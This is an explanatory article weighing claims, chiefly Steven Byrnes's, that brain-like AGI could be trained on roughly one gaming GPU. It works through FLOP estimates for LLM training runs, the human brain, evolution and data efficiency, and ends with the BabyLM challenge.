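# Claims that a future AI paradigm will need far less compute than deep learning

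## What is claimed, and how compute requirements are measured

Most of today's artificial intelligence uses deep learning, a family of methods in which a computer gradually adjusts the numbers inside a large neural network until the network does well on its training examples. Large language models (LLMs) are the best-known result. Developers train them first to predict text, and then on feedback and tasks. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for months. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

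A minority of researchers, and some well-funded start-ups, expect another AI paradigm to match or exceed deep learning's abilities with a small fraction of the resources. A paradigm here means a family of AI methods that share one basic way of learning or computing. Different claims concern different resources, and it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI built on the learning principles of the human brain, makes the strongest current version of the claim. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that artificial general intelligence (AGI), thinking at human level and human speed, will need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", both to train from scratch and to run. He also puts the training compute at 1,000 times less than developers were using for LLMs in 2022. By AGI he means a system that could write a business plan,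 found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention, which he thinks LLMs will never manage, however large they get. He bases the guess on his views about what the brain computes, and says he won't defend it in the essay.

### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a trained system, and inference compute is the number used each time the finished system runs. Because the totals are so large, people write them with an exponent. For example, 2e25 is a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

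For a neural network of the usual kind, a short formula comes close to the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the network processes in training, counting repeated data each time it is used. Epoch AI's guide to its methods, *Estimation*, explains where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. A second pass, backwards through the network, works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about four more operations per parameter.

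For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or 3.8e25 FLOP. Running the trained model needs only the forward pass, which takes 2N, or about 8e11 FLOP per token. Users would have to put some 47 trillion tokens through the model before running it had used as much compute as training it. For "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's blocks, N should count only the active parameters, so two models of the same advertised size can need quite different amounts of compute to train.

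Many developers keep N and D secret. Analysts then estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice, which is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute this way, using second-hand reports about the chips and the duration. It gives every estimate a margin of error, which is a factor of 3 in either direction for the best documented models, 10 for the middling ones and 31 for the speculative ones. Even the widest of these margins could not account for a claimed 1,000-fold saving, but the margin of error could often account for a claimed 5-fold saving.

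### The largest training runs

In its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1e25 and GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26 (a speculative figure) and xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6e26. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. It used 246 million chip-hours on H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip of those years, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and it cost about $490 million. Epoch AI warns that these figures rest on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

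Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on whether anyone will pass 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, lists it as the largest model to date. The most likely reason for a year without a new record is secrecy. The closed frontier models of 2026 have no published estimates of training compute, and even in 2025 Epoch AI gave none for several models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch usually infers training compute from benchmark scores. This method fails for reasoning models like o1 and o3 because they raise their scores by computing for longer when in use.

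Byrnes's claim about a single gaming card is somewhat bolder than his factor of 1,000. He takes GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP, as his example of a 2022 model, so a thousandth of it is 2e22. His example of a gaming card, in the earlier essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), is the Nvidia RTX 4090, which he rates at 8.3e13 FLOP/s. At that rate the card would need more than seven years to perform 2e22 FLOP, though its low-precision modes are several times faster and might reduce this to a year or two. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes allows that training on one card might take many months, and says he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. The Grok 4 figures imply that an H100 performs about 5.6e14 FLOP/s in practice, so ten of them would take six weeks, which is close enough to his estimate for a guess of this kind.

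The choice of baseline matters more. Compared with Grok 4 instead of GPT-4, the same 2e22 FLOP is a 25,000-fold saving. Any such ratio needs a date, because LLMs have grown while Byrnes's claim has stayed the same.

### Three ways a new method could be cheaper

A count of FLOP means little until one knows what performance it bought. For a given method the relation between the two often follows a scaling law, a fitted formula of this shape:

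error = a × C^(-b)

The number a sets the height of the whole error curve, and b sets how fast the error falls as compute grows. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) find that such laws have predicted performance very well over a limited range, and they cite cases where the simple form does not hold.

If an old method has a = 1 and b = 0.1, with compute measured in a convenient unit, its error is about 0.50 with 1,000 units and 0.25 with a million. Halving the error requires 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute, which is roughly why progress by scaling is so expensive.

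A method with half the a and the same b would make half the errors at every compute budget. Since halving the error takes 1,024 times more compute, the new method would match the old one with 1,024 times less compute, whatever the budget.

A larger b works differently. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the new method needs only the square root of the old method's compute, so the saving depends on how much compute the old method was using:

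| Old method's compute | Its error | Compute needed if a is halved | Compute needed if b is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | about 1 | about 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.13 | about 1,000,000 | about 32,000 |

The last column shows a scale-dependent improvement, a change of method whose saving grows with the amount of compute. A researcher with a small budget would measure a saving of about 32 times and might never learn that it reaches 32,000 times with more compute. Small experiments can also overstate a method's benefit, because a method with a lower a but a smaller b does better at first and falls behind as compute grows.

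The old method may also never reach the target error. Fitted scaling laws often have the form error = E + a × C^(-b), where C is compute, and no amount of compute takes the error below E. If E is 0.2 and a task requires an error of 0.1, a new method that reaches 0.1 with a million units of compute can't be compared with the old one, because no amount of compute would be enough for the old method. Calling the saving infinite isn't very informative.

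Byrnes holds that LLMs will never become AGI, so his factor of 1,000 compares the compute needed for an AGI with the compute needed for GPT-4, which isn't an AGI by his definition. This is a fair comparison of compute budgets, but it isn't a gain in compute efficiency in the ordinary sense, which concerns how little training compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. No benchmark that could be given to both systems today would confirm or refute it. Byrnes acknowledges this in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he calls the familiar curves of compute against performance irrelevant to the next paradigm and points out that the curves for transformers (the network design behind LLMs) and the older LSTM networks already differ. They do, but that doesn't show whether the next difference will be a factor of 2 or of 1,000.

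Compute efficiency improves quickly even without a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it rose about threefold a year for image recognition over the past decade, mostly through many small changes, and cite an estimate of sixfold for modern AI models. At threefold a year, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. A claim about a new paradigm is interesting only if it goes beyond this, to either a sudden jump or an ability that the small changes don't lead to.

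### Who claims what

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, thinks AGI might eventually run on less hardware than Byrnes estimates, but he allows far more time to get there. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity levelled off at running an AGI on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. He thinks a 286, a chip from 1982, would probably be enough if a superintelligence did the programming. Byrnes doubts the 286 claim, partly because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

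The start-ups mostly talk about data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes, which has raised $180 million, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The company's own systems have yet to match that efficiency. Core Automation, the company of former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to build models that need 100 times less data.

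Other critics of LLMs give no such multiple. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the architecture and wants systems built around a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, want to combine neural networks with symbolic parts such as explicit rules or a search through small programs. Pathway, a start-up with its own alternative to the transformer, bases its case on the cost of running a model.

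| Who | The claim in brief | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | AGI trained from scratch on about one gaming card, with 1,000 times less than the LLMs of 2022 | Training compute |
| Yudkowsky | AGI on a 1995 home computer, as an eventual limit | Inference compute |
| Flapping Airplanes | People learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models | Data |
| Core Automation | Models that need 100 times less data | Data |
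| LeCun | World models in place of LLMs | Architecture; no fixed saving |
| Marcus, Chollet | Neural networks joined to rules or program search | Symbolic parts; no fixed saving |
| Pathway | A replacement for the transformer that costs less to run | Running cost |

A reduction in one of these quantities does not imply a reduction in another. Data is the easiest example, because D appears in C = 6ND. Suppose a new method could train a model of Llama's size on a hundredth of the text. Training compute would also fall a hundredfold if the network went through that text once, but it would return to 3.8e25 FLOP if the network needed a hundred passes. Investors in data efficiency may not mind. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, which explains the fund's stake in the company, says that data, not compute, is the bottleneck to further scaling.

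Energy use can also change without any change in compute. A chip that did the same arithmetic on a tenth of the electricity would have cut the energy used to train Grok 4 from 310 gigawatt-hours to 31, but the training would still have taken 5e26 FLOP.

The cost of running AI models and the compute used to train them have moved in opposite directions for years. Epoch AI finds that the price of running an LLM at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, while the compute in frontier training runs grew fivefold a year. Even if training needed no compute, providing AI would still require compute for inference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* includes an estimate that OpenAI spends 44 per cent of its compute on inference.

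Byrnes's figures show how weakly the compute needed to run an AGI can constrain the compute needed to train it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives 75 per cent odds that a single RTX 4090 will be enough to run a human-level AGI, once people have had a few years to refine the method. Running it for a year would take about 2.6e21 FLOP. Raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes roughly 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work, and if the ratio holds for AGI, training would take about 5e22 FLOP, which is within reach of a small laboratory. But Byrnes also cites Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million, a figure that Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated from language models. At a ratio of 300 million, training the same AGI to run on the same card would take 8e29 FLOP, or about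 1,600 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

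## The human brain as evidence that little compute is enough

Byrnes bases his figure of one gaming card on the human brain. A newborn can become a competent engineer in about 20 years without any upgrade to the brain's hardware. If some number of FLOP per second is enough to do the brain's work, a computer that fast with the right software could do what people do, and 20 years at that speed would be enough to train it. The hard part is working out how many FLOP per second would match the activity of the brain's cells.

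### Synapses, spikes and FLOP

The usual reference is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. He relied most on the "mechanistic" method, which counts the signals between neurons and assigns each a number of arithmetic operations.

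A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. At each synapse the spike pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse, called its weight. Learning consists largely of changes in these weights. The cost of passing spikes along is then:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

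The brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses by most estimates. Carlsmith puts the total number of synapses between 1e14 and 1e15.

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells and miss the silent ones. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses every second.

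The number of FLOP needed for each arriving spike is the least certain factor. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Eight-bit arithmetic would probably be precise enough, since most estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at five bits or less. But the effect of a real spike also rises and fades over some milliseconds, as channels in the cell membrane open and close, and one published lower bound for tracking this change is 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100. Multiplying the three factors gives a range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

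The estimate must also include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. Carlsmith notes in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), that the same range would allow 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. The upper figure is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic model of the currents through a neuron's membrane, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary. He thinks the range probably covers learning too, though he is less sure. He adds no substantial compute for the brain's other signals, such as slow-spreading chemicals and local electric fields, because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

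Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 1e21 is needed. These figures estimate how much compute would be sufficient. The minimum could be much lower, because a more efficient design than the brain's might need less. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

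As a rough check, Carlsmith looks at software that does part of the brain's job. An efficient image classifier uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognize around ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 1e10 FLOP/s. He then scales this up to account for the small share of the brain that does this work and the ways human vision is still better, and gets between 1e13 and 3e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The agreement with the mechanistic range deserves less weight because Carlsmith himself describes two of the scaling factors as very made-up.

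### Byrnes's reductions

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes lowers this estimate. He prefers 1e14 synapses to 1e15, because the higher number comes partly from an unexplained figure in a talk and partly from treating every neuron as a large cortical cell. He also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1. That leaves 1e13 to 1e14 spikes arriving at synapses per second, and he allows one FLOP for each. On one account he finds plausible, much of what happens in a cortical neuron's branches amounts to simple ANDs and ORs, which would take even less compute.

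Byrnes's largest reduction comes from his view that programmers who understood the brain's learning method could run it directly, without simulating neurons. He compares simulating neurons to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which takes a laptop orders of magnitude longer than multiplying them directly. He also cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Emulating it perfectly in software required a 3-gigahertz PC, but emulators that were good enough to play had worked on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. He suggests that running the brain's learning method directly would reduce the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 100, but admits that he offers no justification for the number.

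Byrnes arrives at 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, close to the 8.3e13 of an RTX 4090. When he wrote in 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for an AGI five years after its first demonstration was 3e17 FLOP/s, 3,000 times his bound, even though the question set a lower bar for AGI than he did. The counts of synapses and spikes are enough to reach 1e14 without the suggested factor of 100, but he needs that factor later for training.

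The chip would also need enough memory to hold what the system knows. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He supposed that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in an LLM, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He also supposed that GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4, holds 100 times more of this knowledge than any person, in roughly 100 gigabytes. A tenth of the cortex would then hold about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also come to about 10 gigabytes, which is about a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 1e14 synapses.

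In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who was said to know at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also conceded that he had confused the useful information in a brain with the capacity it needs to learn, which may be much larger because a learner has to keep track of many guesses that turn out wrong. He says that neither correction changes his conclusion much, but the first seems to matter more than he allows. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could hold 10 gigabytes and go through them 100 times a second. It couldn't hold 100 gigabytes, and a card with enough memory but the same speed could go through them only ten times a second.

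### A lifetime of computation

Twenty years is about 6.3e8 seconds, and thirty years is about 9.5e8. Multiplying either number by the brain's assumed speed in FLOP per second gives the total computation a brain performs during a person's upbringing, a figure that forecasters of AI timelines also use. For comparison, training Grok 4 took about 5e26 FLOP.

| Assumed speed of the brain, FLOP/s | FLOP in 20 years | FLOP in 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with the lifetime |
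|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 6.3e22 | 9.5e22 | 5,300 to 7,900 times as much |
| 1e15 (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 6.3e23 | 9.5e23 | 530 to 790 times as much |
| 1e17 (top of the mechanistic range) | 6.3e25 | 9.5e25 | 5 to 8 times as much |
| 1e21 (under 10 per cent chance of needing more) | 6.3e29 | 9.5e29 | less than a thousandth as much |

If the brain's work takes no more than about 5e17 FLOP/s, xAI has already used more computation on one model, Grok 4, than a person uses in growing up. Yet Grok 4 is not an AGI in Byrnes's sense. He attributes this to the method, which is a reasonable inference if the estimate of the brain's speed is roughly right and nothing important happened before birth. The objections below are to these two assumptions.

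First, though, Byrnes's own numbers need to fit together. A lifetime at 1e14 FLOP/s takes 6.3e22 FLOP, and the hardware he mentions can do considerably less in the time he mentions. (The H100 figure uses the speed implied by Grok 4's training, and six months stands in for the "many months" he allows a single card.)

| Hardware and time | FLOP performed | Shortfall against 6.3e22 |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 for two weeks | 1.0e20 | 630-fold |
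| One RTX 4090 for six months | 1.3e21 | 48-fold |
| Ten H100s for two weeks | 6.8e21 | 9-fold |

Byrnes expects the third row and doesn't claim the first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he attributes the short schedule to learning 100 or more times faster than humans, through faster chips, many copies learning in parallel, and the removal of human inefficiencies. Only the last reduces the FLOP needed, while the other two finish the same work sooner. Without that reduction, finishing in two weeks would take about 93 H100s, or 630 gaming cards.

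So he must assume that 1e14 FLOP/s is too high by a factor of about 9 for the ten H100s, or about 50 for the single card. His headline figure, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute or 2e22 FLOP, already assumes a threefold reduction. These factors are all within the factor of 100 that he held in reserve. His claims are consistent, but the ones that require the least compute depend on the one number he gives without justification. The weaker claim, that training needs about a hundred data-centre chips for two weeks, doesn't depend on it.

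### Why training costs so little more than running

The compute used to train a human brain is about 20 times the compute it uses to run for a year. Karnofsky suggested a ratio of several hundred million for AI, which is about seven orders of magnitude higher. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the gap.

Training an LLM takes 6ND operations, where N is the size of the network and D is the number of training tokens, and running it takes 2N per token. N therefore cancels out of the ratio of training compute to the compute for a year of work, which is three times the training data divided by the tokens processed in that year. At 10 tokens a second, a fast reader's pace, a year comes to about 315 million tokens. Llama 3.1-405B trained on 15.6 trillion, which gives a ratio of about 150,000. A model that learned everything from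 one pass through 20 years of reading at that pace would have a ratio of 60, not far from the human ratio of 20. A ratio of 300 million would need 100 million years' worth of reading. The gap between LLMs and humans on this measure is therefore mostly due to the amount of training data, and a child hears far fewer words than an LLM reads.

Some people, including the researcher Carl Shulman, explain the human figure by mortality. Developers of LLMs use fitted rules to balance a network's size against its training data, and by those rules a network as large as the brain should train for millions of years. Early humans died long before that, so evolution was limited to shorter training. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation, partly because people's skills tend to level off with practice and partly because rules fitted to transformers may not apply to the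 cortex. Even if Shulman is right, his explanation is not an argument against training with little compute, because people reach human level after only 20 years of learning.

### What evolution had already done

A more serious objection is that the 20 years may be only the last stage of training. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, included an "evolution anchor" in her 2020 forecasts to allow for this. It counts the computation done by nervous systems over all of evolution, which is far more than any feasible training run could use. One brain running at 1e14 FLOP/s for 500 million years would perform 1.6e30 FLOP, about 3,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. Evolution also acted on whole populations at once, though mostly with much smaller brains.

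Byrnes replies that evolution's results had to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, for the entire body. Llama 3.1-405B takes up roughly 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The genome is too small to list the weights of 1e14 synapses, so most of them must come from growth and experience. Byrnes adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared them for. He thinks the inherited part is mostly the network's layout and some settings, which a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error.

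The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws a different lesson from the same shortage of space in the genome, which he calls the "genomic bottleneck". As The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* explains the idea, the genome holds compact instructions for growing circuits that can do complex things by instinct, which is why animals need so little data. A spider, for example, spins webs by instinct rather than by learning from millions of examples.

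The genome's size limits how much evolution could pass on, but it is weak evidence of how much searching that took, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess. However, the search has to succeed only once. If researchers find the brain's inherited design, each later training run can start from it. They can also examine finished brains, which evolution never did. The evolution anchor would be the right measure only if blindly repeating the search were the only way to find the design, which seems unlikely. The objection still applies if researchers fail to find the inherited part, because they would then have to make up for it with more data and more compute.

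### More computation inside each neuron

Carlsmith's range could also be too low because a neuron may do more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites (branches) have their own electrical behaviour, and some of their channels respond slowly enough that the timing and position of incoming spikes may matter. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) modelled a neuron's behaviour with a deep neural network. Carlsmith calculates that modelling the whole brain this way could take about 1e21 FLOP/s, or 1e10 per neuron, which is 10,000 times the top of his range. Running that model for a 20-year upbringing would take over 1,000 times the training compute of Grok 4, and the argument that AGI needs little compute would fail.

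However, a network that imitates a neuron shows only how much computation is enough to imitate it. The neuron's useful work may need much less, as in Byrnes's calculator example. Such estimates can differ widely, as they do for the retina. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 1e9 calculations per second, while the deep networks that best predict the retina's output seem to need 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Moravec left out some things the retina does, such as anticipating motion, and the deep networks may well include a lot of arithmetic that vision doesn't require.

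Nobody can settle this by observation. Neuroscientists can't record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, and they don't know what task most circuits perform, so they can't tell which details matter to that task. The arguments for the models that need less compute seem better to me than the case for 1e21, but they rest on claims about what a neuron is probably for.

### Sparse work on dense hardware

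Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physical limits of brains and computers, accepts Byrnes's figure of 1e14 for the brain's activity but rejects the claim that a single graphics card is enough. He argues that a card reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which uses every number in a large table, whereas the brain's connections are sparse and most of its synapses are idle at any moment. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that a card would need a table with ten times as many entries, mostly zeros, and would have to process it 100 times a second, which comes to 1e17 FLOP/s.

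Memory raises the hardware requirement further. A GPU is efficient when it fetches a weight once and uses it for many calculations, but simulating a single brain would use each weight only about once per fetch. At one byte per FLOP, 1e14 FLOP/s needs 1e14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 supplies 1e12, so the simulation would take 100 of them. Memory capacity is an even tighter limit. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that one GPU of 2021 is fast enough for a brain-sized network but has less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which together could run 1,000 copies of it.

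Byrnes answers that the network doesn't have to be brain-sized, because the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He adds that most of this information must be dormant at any given time, since people sometimes need their memory jogged. Cannell responds that retrieving information from a compact store takes more computation, and that the brain may be bulky to avoid this. Byrnes then estimates that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3e11 FLOP, while the brain's language areas use 3e12 FLOP for a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. If the brain's bulk saved computation, the brain should use fewer FLOP than GPT-3. Cannell gets roughly equal figures from slightly different assumptions, and the inputs are too uncertain to show who is right.

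His objection seriously weakens the claim about one gaming card, especially now that Byrnes has raised his memory estimate. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that training will take little compute. If 1,000 copies could pool what they learned, they would collect 20 years of experience in about a week, using about 175,000 chip-hours, compared with 246 million for Grok 4. Whether copies can pool their learning that well is unknown, and Byrnes's schedule also depends on it.

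### Twenty watts

The brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, does not by itself show that AI wastes computation, although people often cite it as evidence. The energy a computation uses is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, which depends on the hardware. The Transmitter reports that a live conversation with a model like ChatGPT takes at least 100 times the power of a brain, but some of that gap may come from the hardware rather than the number of operations.

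A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Training Grok 4 took 310,000 megawatt-hours, or roughly 88,000 times as much. If the brain runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used 7,900 times as many operations and 11 times as much energy per operation. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, those factors are 790 and 110. Total energy use is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out how much computation the brain does.

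The brain saves energy in ways that a better algorithm on ordinary chips wouldn't copy. Its neurons tolerate noise, and up to 90 per cent of spikes can fail to release any transmitter at a synapse, whereas a digital chip uses energy to keep 0s from turning into 1s. Sparse firing is a partial exception, because it also saves operations if the chip can skip the idle synapses.

Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. Carlsmith uses this to calculate that an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7e21 standard FLOP/s. This is millions of times higher than his middle estimate, and it isn't a strict bound on the FLOP needed to match the brain, because the brain might not work by anything like standard FLOP. Electricity would hardly matter to an AGI's owner, as Byrnes points out that a machine 1,000 times less efficient than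 the brain would cost about $2 an hour to power.

### What an existence proof leaves open

In 20 years, the human brain learns to do everything people do, probably with far less computation than today's largest training runs use. This is good evidence that a method that needs little compute is possible. But we can't infer from it when researchers will discover such a method, or be sure that the first method to work will need so little. Byrnes's main doubt about his own hardware estimate is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain orders of magnitude of computation, and make up for it by using more compute.

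Knowing that the brain's method exists does not make it easy to copy. Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers, and says there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. Even complete access to a working machine may not be enough to understand it. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting patterns in the data but no useful description of how the chip processes information.

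The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. At the highest rate in Carlsmith's range, a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating them would take about 3e8 FLOP/s, less than 1/250,000 of what one RTX 4090 can do. When Carlsmith published his report in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

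## Learning from fewer examples, and whether it saves compute

A child learns to talk, read and argue from far less language than an LLM needs, and the start-ups that promise more data-efficient AI start from this fact. The methods researchers have tried so far save data by using more compute. Many people assume that a method that needed less data would also need less compute, but this is only sometimes true.

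### Words heard and words read

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). That adds up to between 26 and 91 million words by age 13. Reading for an hour a day would add about 5 million a year. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, and that LLMs typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more.

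The largest open models now go well beyond that multiple. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. That is 130,000 to 450,000 times as many words as the 13-year-old has heard. Alibaba says it trained Qwen3, its 2025 open model family, on 36 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to between 300,000 and 1,000,000. Flapping Airplanes' estimate of 100,000 to 1,000,000 covers about the same range.

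However, a ratio of word counts measures data efficiency only if both learners end up equally good at the same things and learn only from words. Critics of the comparison dispute that either condition holds.

LeCun disputes the claim that children learn from less data than language models. In posts and lectures in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, which makes 1.2e15 bytes. He has since used a rate of about 2 megabytes a second, which makes 1.2e14 bytes. Llama's training text, at three bytes per token, is about 4.7e13 bytes. The child has therefore taken in 25 times as much data as Llama on the first estimate and 2.5 times as much on the second. The second estimate is about as much data as Qwen3's training text.

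Counting bytes probably overstates what the eye contributes. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, and a video of a quiet room compresses to a very small file. Children born blind also learn to speak and reason without any of this input. Still, LeCun's count shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. It also leaves out whatever evolution had already built in.

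The other objection is that LLMs learn far more facts than any person. Llama's training text covered tax law, protein chemistry and the football results of several countries, in several languages. Byrnes supposed that GPT-3 has 100 times more of this kind of knowledge than anyone does. If the need for data grew in proportion to the facts learned, dividing by 100 would reduce Llama's ratio from at least 130,000 to over 1,000. This correction is rough and based on a guess, but some correction is surely due, because no learning method can find a town's population in text that doesn't mention the town. Even a learner as efficient as a person would have to read more than a person does to learn as many facts as Llama.

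### One pass or many

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) splits D, the token count in C = 6ND, into the number of different tokens, U, and the number of passes over them, E:

C = 6 × N × U × E

Data efficiency reduces only U. The compute this saves can be lost to extra passes over the text, a larger network (N), or several networks that learn the text separately and combine their answers. The table below applies this to Llama 3.1-405B. The first row uses 15.6 trillion tokens of text, and the other rows use 15.6 billion.

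| Training plan | Training compute, FLOP | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Llama as Meta trained it | 3.8e25 | |
| A thousandth of the text, one pass | 3.8e22 | 1,000-fold |
| The same, with 32 passes | 1.2e24 | 31-fold |
| 32 passes, by eight separate networks | 9.7e24 | 4-fold |
| 32 passes, by eight networks, each four times larger | 3.9e25 | none |

The compute in the second row is within a factor of two of Byrnes's 2e22 FLOP for a whole AGI. A method that learned from so little text in one pass, without a larger network, would bring compute down to roughly the level he predicts.

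Large brains may be part of why people can learn from so few examples. A person has 1e14 synapses and hears about 120 million tokens of speech by the age of 13, which is some 800,000 synapses per token, whereas Llama had 38 tokens per parameter. A synapse isn't quite a parameter, and speech is only part of what a child learns from. But by the formula, a network of 1e14 parameters that made one pass through 120 million tokens would use 7e22 FLOP, about 500 times less than Llama. Even a network this large would therefore save compute, unless it needed a few hundred passes through the data.

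### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on the amount of language a child encounters. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. Its "Strict" track allowed 100 million words and its "Strict-Small" track 10 million. The organizers' own corpus mixes children's stories, film subtitles, speech addressed to children and a simplified Wikipedia. Other tracks added images or let the model learn from a larger model's feedback. In all, 15 teams entered 32 models.

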